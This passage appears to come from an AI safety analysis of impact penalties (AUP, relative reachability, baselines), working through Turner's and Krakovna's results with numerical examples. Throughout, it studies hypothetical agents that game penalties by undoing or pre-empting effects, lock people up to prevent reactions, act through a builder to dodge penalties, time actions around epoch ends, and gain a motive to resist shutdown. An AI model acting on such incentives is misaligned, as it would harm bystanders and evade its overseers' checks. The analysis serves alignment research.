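The agent's own goal may give it a reason to undo its work. Suppose the goal rewards each of two rescues with 0.5, and the agent loses 0.1 every time it moves the vase. One rescue scores $0.5-0.1=0.4$. Rescuing the vase, putting it back and rescuing it again before it breaks scores $1-0.3=0.7$, so the agent does better by undoing its first rescue, despite the penalty.

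An agent with more work to do may also undo one step to reduce the penalty for a later one. Suppose a robot has propped a door open and is about to start a noisy machine. The noise would have a penalty of 0.5 with the door open and 0.1 with it closed, and closing the door adds 0.05. Closing it therefore lowers the total by 0.35. This is consistent with Lemma 2, because the robot reduces a future penalty without changing the one already accumulated.

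*Ex ante* offsetting, where the agent prepares in advance, relies on the same kind of saving. Turner gives the example of a plan that scores well on the agent's goal but would cause people to react in an impactful way. Suppose the plan is worth 0.6 and the reaction would add 0.5 to the agent's scaled penalty. A preparatory step adds 0.1 to the penalty and prevents the reaction.

| Plan | Value before penalties | Total scaled penalty | Net value |
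|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan at once | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prepare, then carry out the plan | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The accumulated penalty never falls in either plan, so both are consistent with Lemma 2. The agent chooses the plan with the smaller total penalty. Preparation raises the agent's score whenever it adds less penalty than it prevents. It can also make the agent carry out a plan it would otherwise reject. If the plan were worth only 0.4, it would score −0.1 without the preparation and 0.3 with it.

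Turner accepts that AUP alone doesn't exclude this, and relies on intent verification to prevent it. The proof covers only *ex post* offsetting, but his list of desired properties has a single check mark for "No Offsetting", which covers both kinds.

An agent can also combine an action and its reversal. Suppose that lifting the vase and putting it back each have a penalty of 0.4, and that the agent has a button that starts a machine, which lifts the vase and later returns it to the belt. By the end of the epoch the vase is broken whether or not the agent pressed the button, so the long-term penalty for pressing it is zero.

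Turner argues that dividing a plan into finer actions can only raise its penalty. By the triangle inequality, the changes along a route add up to at least the difference between its two ends. The penalty here is 0.8 for the two separate moves and 0 for the combined move. But finer division doesn't help if the machine does the second half of the work, because the agent is idle then and idling isn't penalized. Turner's immediate penalty, calculated right after the action, may include part of the effect, but Lemma 2 doesn't guarantee this.

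Another tactic Turner lists is delaying an effect until after the epoch, when the agent no longer counts it. The accumulated penalty doesn't fall in that case either.

### The open door

Undoing an action is often just tidying up, although so far it has looked like misbehaviour. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an example they credit to Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, so its designers would like it to close the door.

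With the stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing more. Closing the door afterwards does not remove this penalty and may add a second one, since the vase would now survive but would have broken if the agent had stayed idle.

In both the belt and the door examples, the task is worth 0.9, and a difference in what happens to the vase carries a penalty of 0.3. For simplicity, the inaction baseline here counts that difference only once, at the end.

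| Case | Inaction baseline: leave alone / undo | Stepwise baseline with rollout: leave alone / undo | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has lifted a vase off the belt | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.3 | Leave the vase |
| The agent has opened the door | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.3 | Close the door |

Both rows contain the same scores, but the designer wants opposite behaviour. A rule that depends only on these rewards and penalties can't get both cases right. To tell them apart, the agent needs information about what the task is for.

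Lindner and colleagues suggest that whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is the purpose of the task or only a means to it. The agent shouldn't undo the rescue of a vase, because an intact vase is the purpose of the task, but it can close a door it opened only to get to the shop. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt, rather than each consequence that makes the task worth doing. If those consequences carry a penalty and no reward, the agent has a reason to cancel them.

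### Delayed effects

In 2020, Krakovna described this difficulty as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding unwanted offsetting. A rollout lets the stepwise baseline account for damage that an action will cause later. But the agent incurs the penalty when it takes the action, and the baseline then gives it no reason to prevent the damage.

Her example is a car on a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Suppose the trip is worth 0.8 and a collision makes a difference of 0.5.

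| What the agent does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Drives and runs the red light | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Drives and stops at the red light | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 when it accelerates, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more. If it brakes later, it receives another penalty for changing that outcome. A larger penalty could make the agent stay at home, but no positive penalty for the collision makes stopping at the light better than running it. The inaction baseline gives the right result here because nobody gets hurt in the world where the agent never drives.

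One reason to measure actions this way is that people may switch an agent off halfway through a plan, leaving its half-finished work to take its course. Turner wanted AUP to penalise plans that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. An agent building a reactor, for example, receives a larger penalty if it builds the dangerous parts before the safety systems than if it builds the safety systems first. This is sensible if someone may interrupt the work, but less so for driving, where almost any plan is dangerous if the driver suddenly stops acting.

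Lindner and colleagues object that such rollouts let the agent plan a jump but not its landing. They suggest letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy instead. The rollouts would then no longer falsely predict a collision for a car that intends to brake. But this change would also weaken the protection against interruption, since the comparison would assume the agent is still there to finish what it started.

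As with shutdown, a comparison at a single later step misses any effect that comes after that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the two futures at every later step, with more distant steps counting for less. For a goal $x$, they replace the value $V_x(s)$ of a state with

$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_x(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ idle steps from $s$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This deals with effects that would otherwise fall outside the comparison, but it still uses inaction as the standard. Take again the car that crashes in a bend if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would pay nothing for spilling coffee in it, because the crash in the comparison world would have spilled it anyway.

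### Changing the task reward

In 2020, Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline, allowing the agent to offset its effects, and relying on the task reward to protect the results that people want. The agent would earn a reward in every state where the task remains done, not only when it completes the task.

Suppose the agent in the eight-step vase example gets a reward of 0.2 for every step on which the vase is safely off the belt, instead of a single reward of 1. The penalty is still 0.1 per step. Leaving the vase off the belt then earns a net 0.1 on each of eight steps, or 0.8 in total, while putting it back at step 2 earns only 0.1. The agent keeps the vase safe, and an agent in the shopping example would still have a reason to close the door.

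Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent finish the task regardless of the other damage this causes. They also point out that many tasks have no distinct finished state. A robot that sorts parcels all day, for example, collects rewards as it works.

Their remaining objection is that an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing its task has a reason to stay switched on. In the vase example, if a person switches the agent off after step 2, it loses six further rewards of 0.1 each, or 0.6 in total. The designer has then removed a motive to undo the rescue by adding a motive to resist shutdown. How serious this is depends on the goal. If the agent values an intact vase whether or not it is running, it loses nothing by being shut down as long as the vase stays safe. But a standard learning agent values the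 rewards it receives, which stop when it is switched off.

For cases where the designer can't reward the lasting result, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. When the agent lifts the vase and gets its reward, the comparison world starts again with the vase off the belt, so the agent is penalized for putting the vase back but not for idling. But on the way to the shop, the agent hasn't received a reward yet, so the door is still closed in the comparison world and the agent has a reason to close the real one.

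This handles both examples, but only if rewards are rare. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again. An agent that reaches the shop with the door still open has a similar problem, since the open door becomes part of the new comparison world. Krakovna's version therefore still needs a rollout at each restart to detect damage that has not happened yet.

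### Later attempts to separate the two kinds of undoing

Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the problem of offsetting was unsolved and called for a new baseline that would prevent only unwanted offsetting. Some later work still uses the stepwise baseline, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* in 2025. Other proposals change how the penalty treats time.

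*All’s Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 paper on penalties based on the distance between states, proves that the total size of its penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the penalty for a single step as

$$\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline at step $t$. When the agent adds up these terms, discounting later steps by $\gamma$, the intermediate distances cancel. If the initial distance is zero, only $\gamma^T d_T$ remains, where $T$ is the last step.

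Individual terms can be negative, so Lemma 2 is false for this penalty. With $\gamma=1$, an agent that moves 0.3 away from the baseline and then returns receives a penalty of 0.3 followed by one of −0.3. This suits an agent that has to disturb something temporarily. With the inaction baseline, however, the agent also receives a canceling negative penalty for putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The theorem shows that temporary effects add no net penalty, but which effects should be temporary must be specified through the baseline and the task reward.

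Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited number of steps and compares it with inaction over the same period. The comparison then restarts from the state the agent has reached. This gives the agent a reason to clean up recent effects but not to reverse old ones. They argue that reversing old changes is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. They acknowledge that unwanted offsetting can still occur within the period, and that the comparison can miss effects that appear after it ends.

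The length of the period doesn't distinguish the vase from the door. With a five-step period and the original reward of 1, leaving the rescued vase alone until the end of the period scores $1-0.5=0.5$, while putting it back after one step scores 0.9. Whether the vase stays safe also depends on when the period ends. If the agent rescues the vase on the last step, it has no time to put the vase back, and the next comparison begins with the vase safe.

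Lindner and colleagues address the distinction most directly, with a causal proposal. It requires a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For a task with a clear goal state, the agent would not be allowed to undo the direct effects of that state, but could offset anything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent must not undo that effect. Opening the door comes before reaching the shop and isn't an effect of it, so the agent may close the door.

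This gives the right answer in both cases if somebody can supply the graph. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem, and they don't prove that their rule separates wanted from unwanted undoing in general. The rule has a problem even with a perfect graph, because a goal state can have bad effects as well as good ones. If taking the vase off the belt also sets off an alarm, the alarm is a direct effect of the goal state, and the rule would stop the agent from switching it off.

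## Can it be proved that the agent will neither restrain other people nor act through them?

An agent with no reason to undo its own work may still have a reason to restrain other people (clinginess) or to get them to cause effects on its behalf (scapegoating).

### The dish on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues designed a simulated sushi restaurant in 2018 to test for clinginess, which they call interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish forward one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by two equally long routes, and it takes the dish off the belt on only one of them.

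Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish when the baseline was the starting state. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains an uneaten dish. If that loss carries a penalty of 0.5 and moving the dish off the belt carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent lowers its penalty by 0.4 by keeping the dish from the customer. With either inaction baseline, the agents left the dish alone, because the customer also eats it in the comparison world.

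An agent can pass this test even when its penalty has no effect. One penalty measured only how hard it was to return to the starting state. In this restaurant the agent can never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't influence the route. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, on a scale where 0 means taking the dish and 1 is the desired behaviour. The test also can't detect a motive to restrain people who are responding to the agent, because the customer eats regardless of what the agent does.

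### Turner's dilemma

*Towards a New Impact Measure* opens with the tradeoff between restraining other people and acting through them, which Turner had worked out earlier in 2018. An agent penalized for everyone's effects has a reason to prevent other people's, but if the penalty leaves out other people's effects, the agent has a reason to have them do its "dirty work".

The dilemma assumes that the agent can pick out the people around it, predict what they will do and attribute each effect to someone. Turner's original analysis assumed the agent was omniscient. Clinginess also requires that the agent be penalized less for restraining people than for what they would otherwise do, since locking someone in a room is itself an effect. Scapegoating requires that the agent wants the effect and can easily influence people.

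Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 if a partition wall comes down. Removing the wall is an effect of size 0.7. A painter is about to repaint an office (size 0.3) for reasons unrelated to the robot. A neighbour will move out if the wall is removed (0.2). The robot could lock either of them in a room (0.1), or ask a builder to remove the wall (0.05 for the request). The table shows the penalty the robot avoids through each of these actions.

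| What the penalty counts | Lock up the painter | Lock up the neighbour | Use the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change since the start | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Every difference from the world where the robot stays idle | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Only what the robot does itself | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.65 |

Both halves of the dilemma hold with these numbers. A robot that counts every change gains by locking up the painter, and a robot that excuses other people gains by using the builder. An intermediate rule is to count differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Under this rule, the robot leaves the painter alone, because she would have painted anyway, and gains nothing by using the builder, who would not have touched the wall unprompted. But it still has a motive to lock up the neighbour, who leaves only because of what the robot did.

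Excusing the neighbour's departure as well would bring scapegoating back, because the builder is also a person responding to the robot and would have to be excused too. Turner saw no neutral way to distinguish forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which the person merely decides to break it.

### A definition of interference

The one formal theorem against clinginess is in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). Its premise is that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, and losing some of this reward works like a penalty.

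Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps the best policy for that task takes to reach the goal from state $s$. In a deterministic environment, the task is worth $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ if the agent can reach the goal and nothing if it can't, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

On its own, this reward makes the agent clingy. The paper's example has two states, which can stand for an uneaten dish ($x_0$) and an eaten one ($x_1$). The default action leads irreversibly from $x_0$ to $x_1$, but the agent can instead stay in $x_0$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and both future tasks equally likely, the agent earns a total auxiliary reward of 0.545 if it takes the default action. If it stays in $x_0$, it earns 0.95, because it can still reach both states.

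To remove this motive, Krakovna and colleagues add a reference agent. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, for example doing nothing. After $T$ steps the real agent is in state $s_T$, and an agent that had followed $\pi'$ from the start would be in state $s'_T$. Both then set out for the goal of the future task, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. The auxiliary reward at step $T$ becomes

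$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T,s'_T)=\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))},$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of future tasks. If the customer would have eaten the dish by default, the reference agent can't complete any task that involves the dish, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

Interference, in their informal definition, is departing from the baseline policy for some purpose other than the current task. To make this precise, they set the task reward to zero and add up what remains:

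$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb E\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}\gamma^T r_{\text{aux}}(s_T,s'_T).$$

An interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi$ has $W_\pi(s_0)>W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, which means that an agent with no task would still do better by departing from the baseline.

### The proof

Proposition 2 rules this out in a deterministic environment: $W_\pi(s_0)\le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every policy $\pi$. The proof has three steps.

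1. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as either of them, so $\max(N_i(s_T),N_i(s'_T))\ge N_i(s'_T)$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller value, and $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),N_i(s'_T))}\le\gamma^{N_i(s'_T)}$.
2. The weights $\gamma^T$, $(1-\gamma)\beta$ and $F(i)$ are never negative, so the inequality survives when we multiply by them and add up over all tasks and steps.
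3. The resulting upper bound is exactly what the baseline policy earns. An agent that follows $\pi'$ is in the same state as the reference agent at every step, so the two distances are equal and so is their maximum.

In the two-state example, the default still earns 0.545, but holding on to the dish now earns only 0.5. The agent no longer gets credit for being able to return to the uneaten dish, and it is one step further from the eaten one.

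The proof is valid, but the only fact it uses about $\pi'$ is that the reference agent follows it. If the designer chose "keep the door locked" as the baseline policy, the same proof would show that an idle agent does best by keeping the door locked. Any respect the agent shows for other people comes from the choice of baseline, which the paper takes as given.

The inequality also allows ties. If saving the dish doesn't make any future task slower, saving it earns the same reward as leaving it, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Krakovna and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment their reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which penalizes only losses of options. AUP also penalizes gains, so it would penalize the agent for saving the dish.

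The proof also gives every step the weight $1-\gamma$, which is correct only if the episode never ends, because the full definition gives an episode's final state weight 1. Suppose future tasks are worth 1 in total while the dish is whole and 0.5 once the customer has eaten it at step 3. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, an idle agent earns about 0.64. An agent that ends the episode at step 1, before the meal, earns 1. This agent restrains nobody, but it has an interference incentive by the paper's definition.

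Krakovna and colleagues tested their reward in a version of the sushi restaurant where taking the dish requires a longer route. The agent took the dish in every episode without a reference agent and never took it with one. When a small neural network estimated the values of future tasks, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. The theorem's prediction therefore held closely even with approximate values, though the environment was chosen to fit the theorem's assumptions.

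### A person who may knock over a vase

The third step of the proof fails if the environment is random. In the paper's example, the agent stands idle in a room, and there is a 10% chance that a person comes in and knocks over a vase. Designers want the agent to let the person do this, and not to break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases.

The paper's formula for random environments draws the real agent's run and the reference agent's run independently. Even if both agents follow the baseline policy, the vase may end up broken in one run and whole in the other. In a simple example with no discount for time, the only future task requires the vase and is worth 1 if the vase is whole in both runs.

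| What the agent does | Expected value, independent runs | Expected value, same random seed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Keeps the person away from the vase | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaks the vase | 0 | 0 |

When the runs are independent, the agent gains 0.09 by keeping the person away. The reference agent's vase still breaks in 10% of runs, but the real agent avoids the cases in which only its own vase would have broken. This gives it an interference incentive, so Proposition 2 is false here.

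Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this by conditioning on the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. With the seed fixed, the person either is or is not going to knock over the vase, and the real and reference agents face the same person. The environment is then deterministic, so Proposition 2 applies to each seed separately, and averaging over seeds preserves the inequality. The seed must also cover the future task. Otherwise two agents in the same state could take different numbers of steps to reach the goal, and the agent could gain by moving somewhere with a more predictable route.

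This requires far more of the agent's model than ordinary prediction does. Suppose the person knocks over the vase 10% of the time whether the agent hums or stays silent. In one model, clumsiness depends only on the person's day, so a vase that falls when the agent hums would also have fallen in silence. In another, humming and silence each bring a fresh 10% chance, and the two outcomes differ in 18% of cases. Both models make the same predictions, and the agent can never observe both outcomes in the same situation, so it can't learn from experience of that situation which model is right. Yet the repair gives different comparisons under the two models. In a simulator, a programmer can find out which is right by running it twice from the same seed. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

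### When the agent has a task

Proposition 2 concerns an agent with no task reward, so it has no reason to provoke anybody. In the earlier wall example, suppose that everything is deterministic and that the auxiliary reward is worth 1 to an idle robot and falls by the amounts given above.

| Plan | Auxiliary reward | Total with a task reward of 1 for removing the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 |
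| Remove the wall and let the neighbour move out | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Remove the wall and lock the neighbour up | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Without the task reward, doing nothing is best, as the theorem requires. With the task reward, the robot removes the wall and locks up the neighbour. Locking her up doesn't help with the task, so it is interference by the paper's informal definition. But it doesn't count as interference under the formal definition, which depends only on whether the baseline is best when there is no task.

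The problem grows with time under the inaction baseline, which the paper recommends. As people adapt to what the robot has done, the real world drifts further from the one in which the robot never acted, so the robot has a continuing reason to hold them back. Turner predicted in 2018 that relative reachability with this baseline would be "incredibly clingy", and compared the two worlds to lines that are not parallel.

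### Turner's case for AUP

Turner's argument that AUP avoids clinginess is informal. He points out that AUP's baseline changes with events, that the agent can't reduce its penalty by *ex post* offsetting, and that inaction always has the smallest possible penalty. The penalty also doesn't depend directly on the state of the world, so the neighbour's departure matters only if it changes what the robot could attain, for instance because she takes the only ladder with her.

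Part of this can be proved. If the agent's own goal gives 0 to every outcome, idling scores 0 and no other plan can score more. AUP therefore has no interference incentive in the sense of the 2020 paper. This also holds in random environments, because AUP compares expected values and the null action has no penalty. Turner doesn't state this result, but it follows from his definitions.

However, averaging can let the agent's effects cancel out. Suppose the agent keeps the person out of the room, which saves the vase in 10% of cases, but clumsily breaks it itself in 10% of cases. The expected attainable utilities are unchanged, so the penalty for the vase is zero, even though the agent has restrained a person and sometimes breaks the vase. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to exclude such cases by comparing with one specific alternative instead of an average.

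Turner's argument also holds for restraint after the fact. Once the wall is gone, the neighbour will leave if the robot does nothing, so the new baseline includes her departure. Stopping her therefore adds to the penalty, while letting her go does not. The result is different if the robot restrains her before the wall is gone. We can treat the sizes above as scaled penalties, which now measure changes in the robot's attainable utilities.

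| Plan | Total scaled penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the wall | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Remove the wall, then lock the neighbour up | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Lock the neighbour up, then remove the wall | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.2 |

The penalty for removing the wall covers everything that would follow if the robot then idled, including the neighbour's reaction. If the robot has already locked her up, she can't react, so the penalty is smaller. This is *ex ante* offsetting with a person as its target. The moving baseline doesn't prevent it, because the robot acts before the baseline moves. Turner lists clinginess, in the sense of reducing people's reactions to the agent's plans, among the tactics that could defeat AUP. His claim that the problem is solved therefore depends on intent verification and on the threat of shutdown if people notice, and he doesn't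 prove that either is enough.

Turner considers it clear that AUP gives no incentive for scapegoating. This is true of the builder in the example, since the penalty for asking him includes the loss of the wall. But when other people act while the robot idles, the penalty counts only the net change at the end. Suppose the robot wants a machine in the next room, and has to open the wall and then rebuild it. If it does the work itself, the scaled penalty is 0.7 for opening the wall and 0.7 for closing it, so it never starts. If the builder opens the wall, brings the machine in and closes the wall again, the robot's long-term penalty covers only the request and any lasting effect of having the machine there. The immediate penalty may add little, because the wall is still standing right after the request, and the robot then has a reason to act through the builder.

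A designer can't remove the remaining clinginess by leaving other people's reactions out of the penalty, because the robot could then avoid the penalty by handing the demolition to the builder. Some ways of reducing reactions are also considerate, such as doing noisy work while the neighbour is away so that she has no reason to move out. This lowers the robot's penalty in the same way as locking her up does, and if both plans have the same penalty and serve the task equally well, AUP doesn't favour the considerate one.

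## Will the agent go on judging its plans as it does now?

A robot that locks up a neighbour so that it can take down a wall later is relying on still choosing to take down the wall when the time comes. Any plan with several steps depends on the agent's later judgement, and so do predictions of what the agent will do.

Turner's list of desired properties uses the term "dynamic consistency" both for stable evaluation over time and for having no incentive to circumvent the penalty, which would rule out paying to restrict later options. (A further demand, that the penalty should apply equally to creating powerful successors, belongs with the problem of subagents, other agents that the first one builds.)

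For an ordinary utility maximiser, these two properties go together. Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans open to the agent, and let $\Pi'$ be what remains after it has given some of them up. If the utility of a plan doesn't depend on which other plans are available, then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'}u(\pi)\ \le\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}u(\pi),$$

because the best plan in a smaller set can't beat the best plan in a larger set that contains it. Such an agent would restrict itself only if it expected its later self to choose badly by its present standards. But an agent with an AUP penalty gives a plan a score that depends on what else the agent could do, so the inequality can fail even if its later self has exactly the same standards.

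### Theorem 4

Theorem 4 in *Towards a New Impact Measure* is about stable evaluation. It assumes a constant ImpactUnit, so the budget $B$ is also constant. For any plan with actions 0 to $n$, the theorem states that the agent's expected evaluation of the plan after $i$ steps equals its evaluation at the start:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[u_A-\frac{P_i+\cdots+P_n}{B}-\text{PastImpacts}\Bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[u_A-\frac{P_0+\cdots+P_n}{B}\Bigr].$$

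In the proof, PastImpacts starts at zero. After $i$ steps it contains the scaled penalties for those steps. These are the terms missing from the sum on the left, so adding them back makes the two sides equal.

Suppose a plan is worth 0.9 by the agent's own goal and its three steps have scaled penalties of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. At the start, the agent values the plan at $0.9-0.6=0.3$. After two steps, only the last penalty remains, but the agent also subtracts PastImpacts, which is $0.2+0.1=0.3$, so it still values the plan at $0.9-0.3-0.3=0.3$. Without PastImpacts, it would then value the plan at 0.6.

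The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't expect its beliefs to shift, on average, in a particular direction. Suppose the penalty for the last step will be 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and the agent will learn which before it takes that step. It will then value the plan at 0.5 or 0.1 respectively, which still averages 0.3. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability meets this condition, because if it expected such a shift, it would already have changed its beliefs. So the theorem allows the agent to change its mind when it learns something, provided it doesn't expect its valuation to rise or fall on average.

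Turner penalizes each action separately partly for this reason. He says that the alternative, comparing the result of the whole plan with inaction, isn't dynamically consistent. Suppose a robot can open a door, fetch a parcel worth 0.9, and then either close the door or leave it open. The penalty is 0.3 if the door ends up in a different position than it would have under inaction. At the start, the robot prefers to close the door at the end, since that plan leaves the door as it was and scores 0.9, against 0.6 for leaving it open. But once the door is open, the robot compares the rest of its plan with idling, which would leave the door open. Closing the door now incurs the 0.3 penalty and leaving it open incurs none, so the robot prefers to leave it open.

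### Past penalties and inaction

The theorem has a gap because its proof leaves out the clause that drops PastImpacts when the rest of the plan consists only of null actions.

This affects the case that led Turner to add PastImpacts. Suppose a robot can press a button, and each press has a one-half chance of completing the robot's task, which is worth 1. Each press has a scaled penalty of 0.15, and the epoch is long enough for as many presses as the robot needs. It takes two presses on average, so "press until it works" is worth $1-0.3=0.7$ at the start. Suppose the first five presses fail. The past penalties then total 0.75.

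| What the robot does after five failures | Value as judged at the start | Value as judged after the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Press until it works | 1 − 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.05 | 1 − 0.30 − 0.75 = −0.05 |
| Stop | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 0 |

At the start, the robot judges that continuing would be better than stopping, even after five failures. Once it has failed five times, it judges stopping to be better. Its beliefs about the button haven't changed, and the ImpactUnit is constant. The ranking reverses because only stopping cancels the past penalties.

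Theorem 4 is therefore false for plans that end in inaction after a penalised step, which includes most plans that finish early. It holds if the remaining steps include at least one real action, or if there are no past penalties. The agent can also mispredict its own behaviour, because Turner's decision rule finds the best plan by assuming that later choices will follow the agent's current evaluation. The robot at first expects to press until it succeeds, but it will give up after five failures.

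Giving up is the safer behaviour here. Without the clause, or with past penalties subtracted from inaction as well, the robot would ignore the penalties it has already incurred and keep pressing indefinitely. Alternatively, a fixed ceiling on the total penalty, with a large loss for exceeding it, would keep the ranking stable. The robot would then plan from the start to stop at the ceiling.

### A recalculated impact unit

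In Turner's full definition the ImpactUnit isn't constant, because the agent keeps the smallest non-zero estimate so far. Turner argues informally that this is still consistent, because the agent calculates present and future impact the same way and never expects its model to change in a particular direction.

Even with unbiased beliefs, an agent can expect to judge its plans differently later, because a running minimum can fall but never rise. Suppose today's unit is 0.05, and tomorrow's estimate will be 0.07 or 0.03 with equal probability. The average estimate is 0.05. But the agent keeps the smaller of today's unit and tomorrow's estimate, so tomorrow's unit will be 0.05 or 0.03, with an average of 0.04. With $N=4$, an action with a raw penalty of 0.1 has a scaled penalty of 0.5 at today's unit. At tomorrow's unit, the scaled penalty will be 0.5 or about 0.83, with an average of about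 0.67. An agent that used today's unit to value tomorrow's action would therefore expect to value it less tomorrow.

The argument works if the agent forecasts the unit separately for each possible course of events and divides each step's penalty by the unit that will apply at that step. Turner seems to intend this, since he writes that future steps are scaled by the updated unit. The agent then already applies an average penalty of 0.67 when it values tomorrow's action. The forecast must also include the possibility that the unit will be zero, in which case every real action has a flat penalty of 1.01.

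Even if the agent evaluates its plans the same way over time, it has a reason to act early, because the penalty for the same action is 0.5 today and 0.67 on average tomorrow. The agent would also gain about 0.17 by preventing the unit from falling. Turner adds a penalty of 1.01 for any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. This penalty applies to an action that only keeps the unit constant if the rule compares tomorrow's unit with what it would have been after inaction, but not if the rule compares it with today's unit.

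### Epochs and sliding horizons

Turner's agent plans up to a fixed date, the end of the current epoch. Its evaluations are comparable because on every day of the epoch it measures the same plan up to that date. Turner thinks that planning a fixed number of steps ahead of the present instead would be dynamically inconsistent.

Suppose a gardening robot earns 0.6 for planting bamboo, no matter when it plants. The bamboo spreads, and each day of growth adds 0.01 to the scaled penalty measured at the end of the period. The penalty measured right after planting is close to zero, because an agent with another goal could easily pull up the young plants. The robot considers planting on day 90.

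| How far ahead the robot plans | Value judged on day 1 | Value judged on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of a fixed epoch, day 100 | 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Over 100 days, counting today | 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.6 − 0.99 = −0.39 |

With the sliding horizon, the robot plans on day 1 to plant late, when most of the growth will fall beyond the horizon. By day 90 the horizon has moved to day 189, so planting on day 90 looks bad and planting on day 189 looks best. The robot postpones planting every day and never does it.

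With the fixed epoch, the robot waits until day 100 and plants the bamboo with almost no penalty. The robot judges its plans the same way throughout, but the garden still fills with bamboo. Turner lists this as a flaw, because the penalty captures less and less of the long-term impact near the end of an epoch, and the agent may wait until then to act. He suggests that people could commit to shutting down an agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting, and asks how reliable this would be.

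An endless epoch would avoid the deadline, but Turner expects it would reduce the long-term ImpactUnit to zero in the real world. The flat penalty would then stop the agent from doing anything.

The end of an epoch also resets PastImpacts, and Theorem 4 doesn't cover comparisons between evaluations made before and after the reset. In the button example, the robot that gave up after five failures starts pressing again on the first day of the new epoch, when pressing is worth 0.7 again, up from −0.05 the day before. The robot ignores everything after the current epoch, so it doesn't plan for this change and has no motive to prevent it.

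### A red button and a blue button

In July 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a small gridworld in which an agent with an AUP penalty gains by restricting itself. A robot can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. It receives a reward $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward $p$ the first time the robot stands on a red button. The robot discounts rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step.

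At $n$ steps from the red button, the robot can attain $p\gamma^n$ on the auxiliary goal. If it moves to a square $m$ steps away, its penalty is the change,

$$p\,|\gamma^n-\gamma^m|.$$

The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. The robot's attainable utility first rises from $p\gamma^7$ to $p\gamma^3$ and then falls back, so it is penalized for both changes. On the long route, which takes 46 steps, the robot moves up to 30 steps away from the red button and comes back. The totals are

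$$\text{short route: } r\gamma^8-2p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7),$$

$$\text{long route: } r\gamma^{46}-2p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30}).$$

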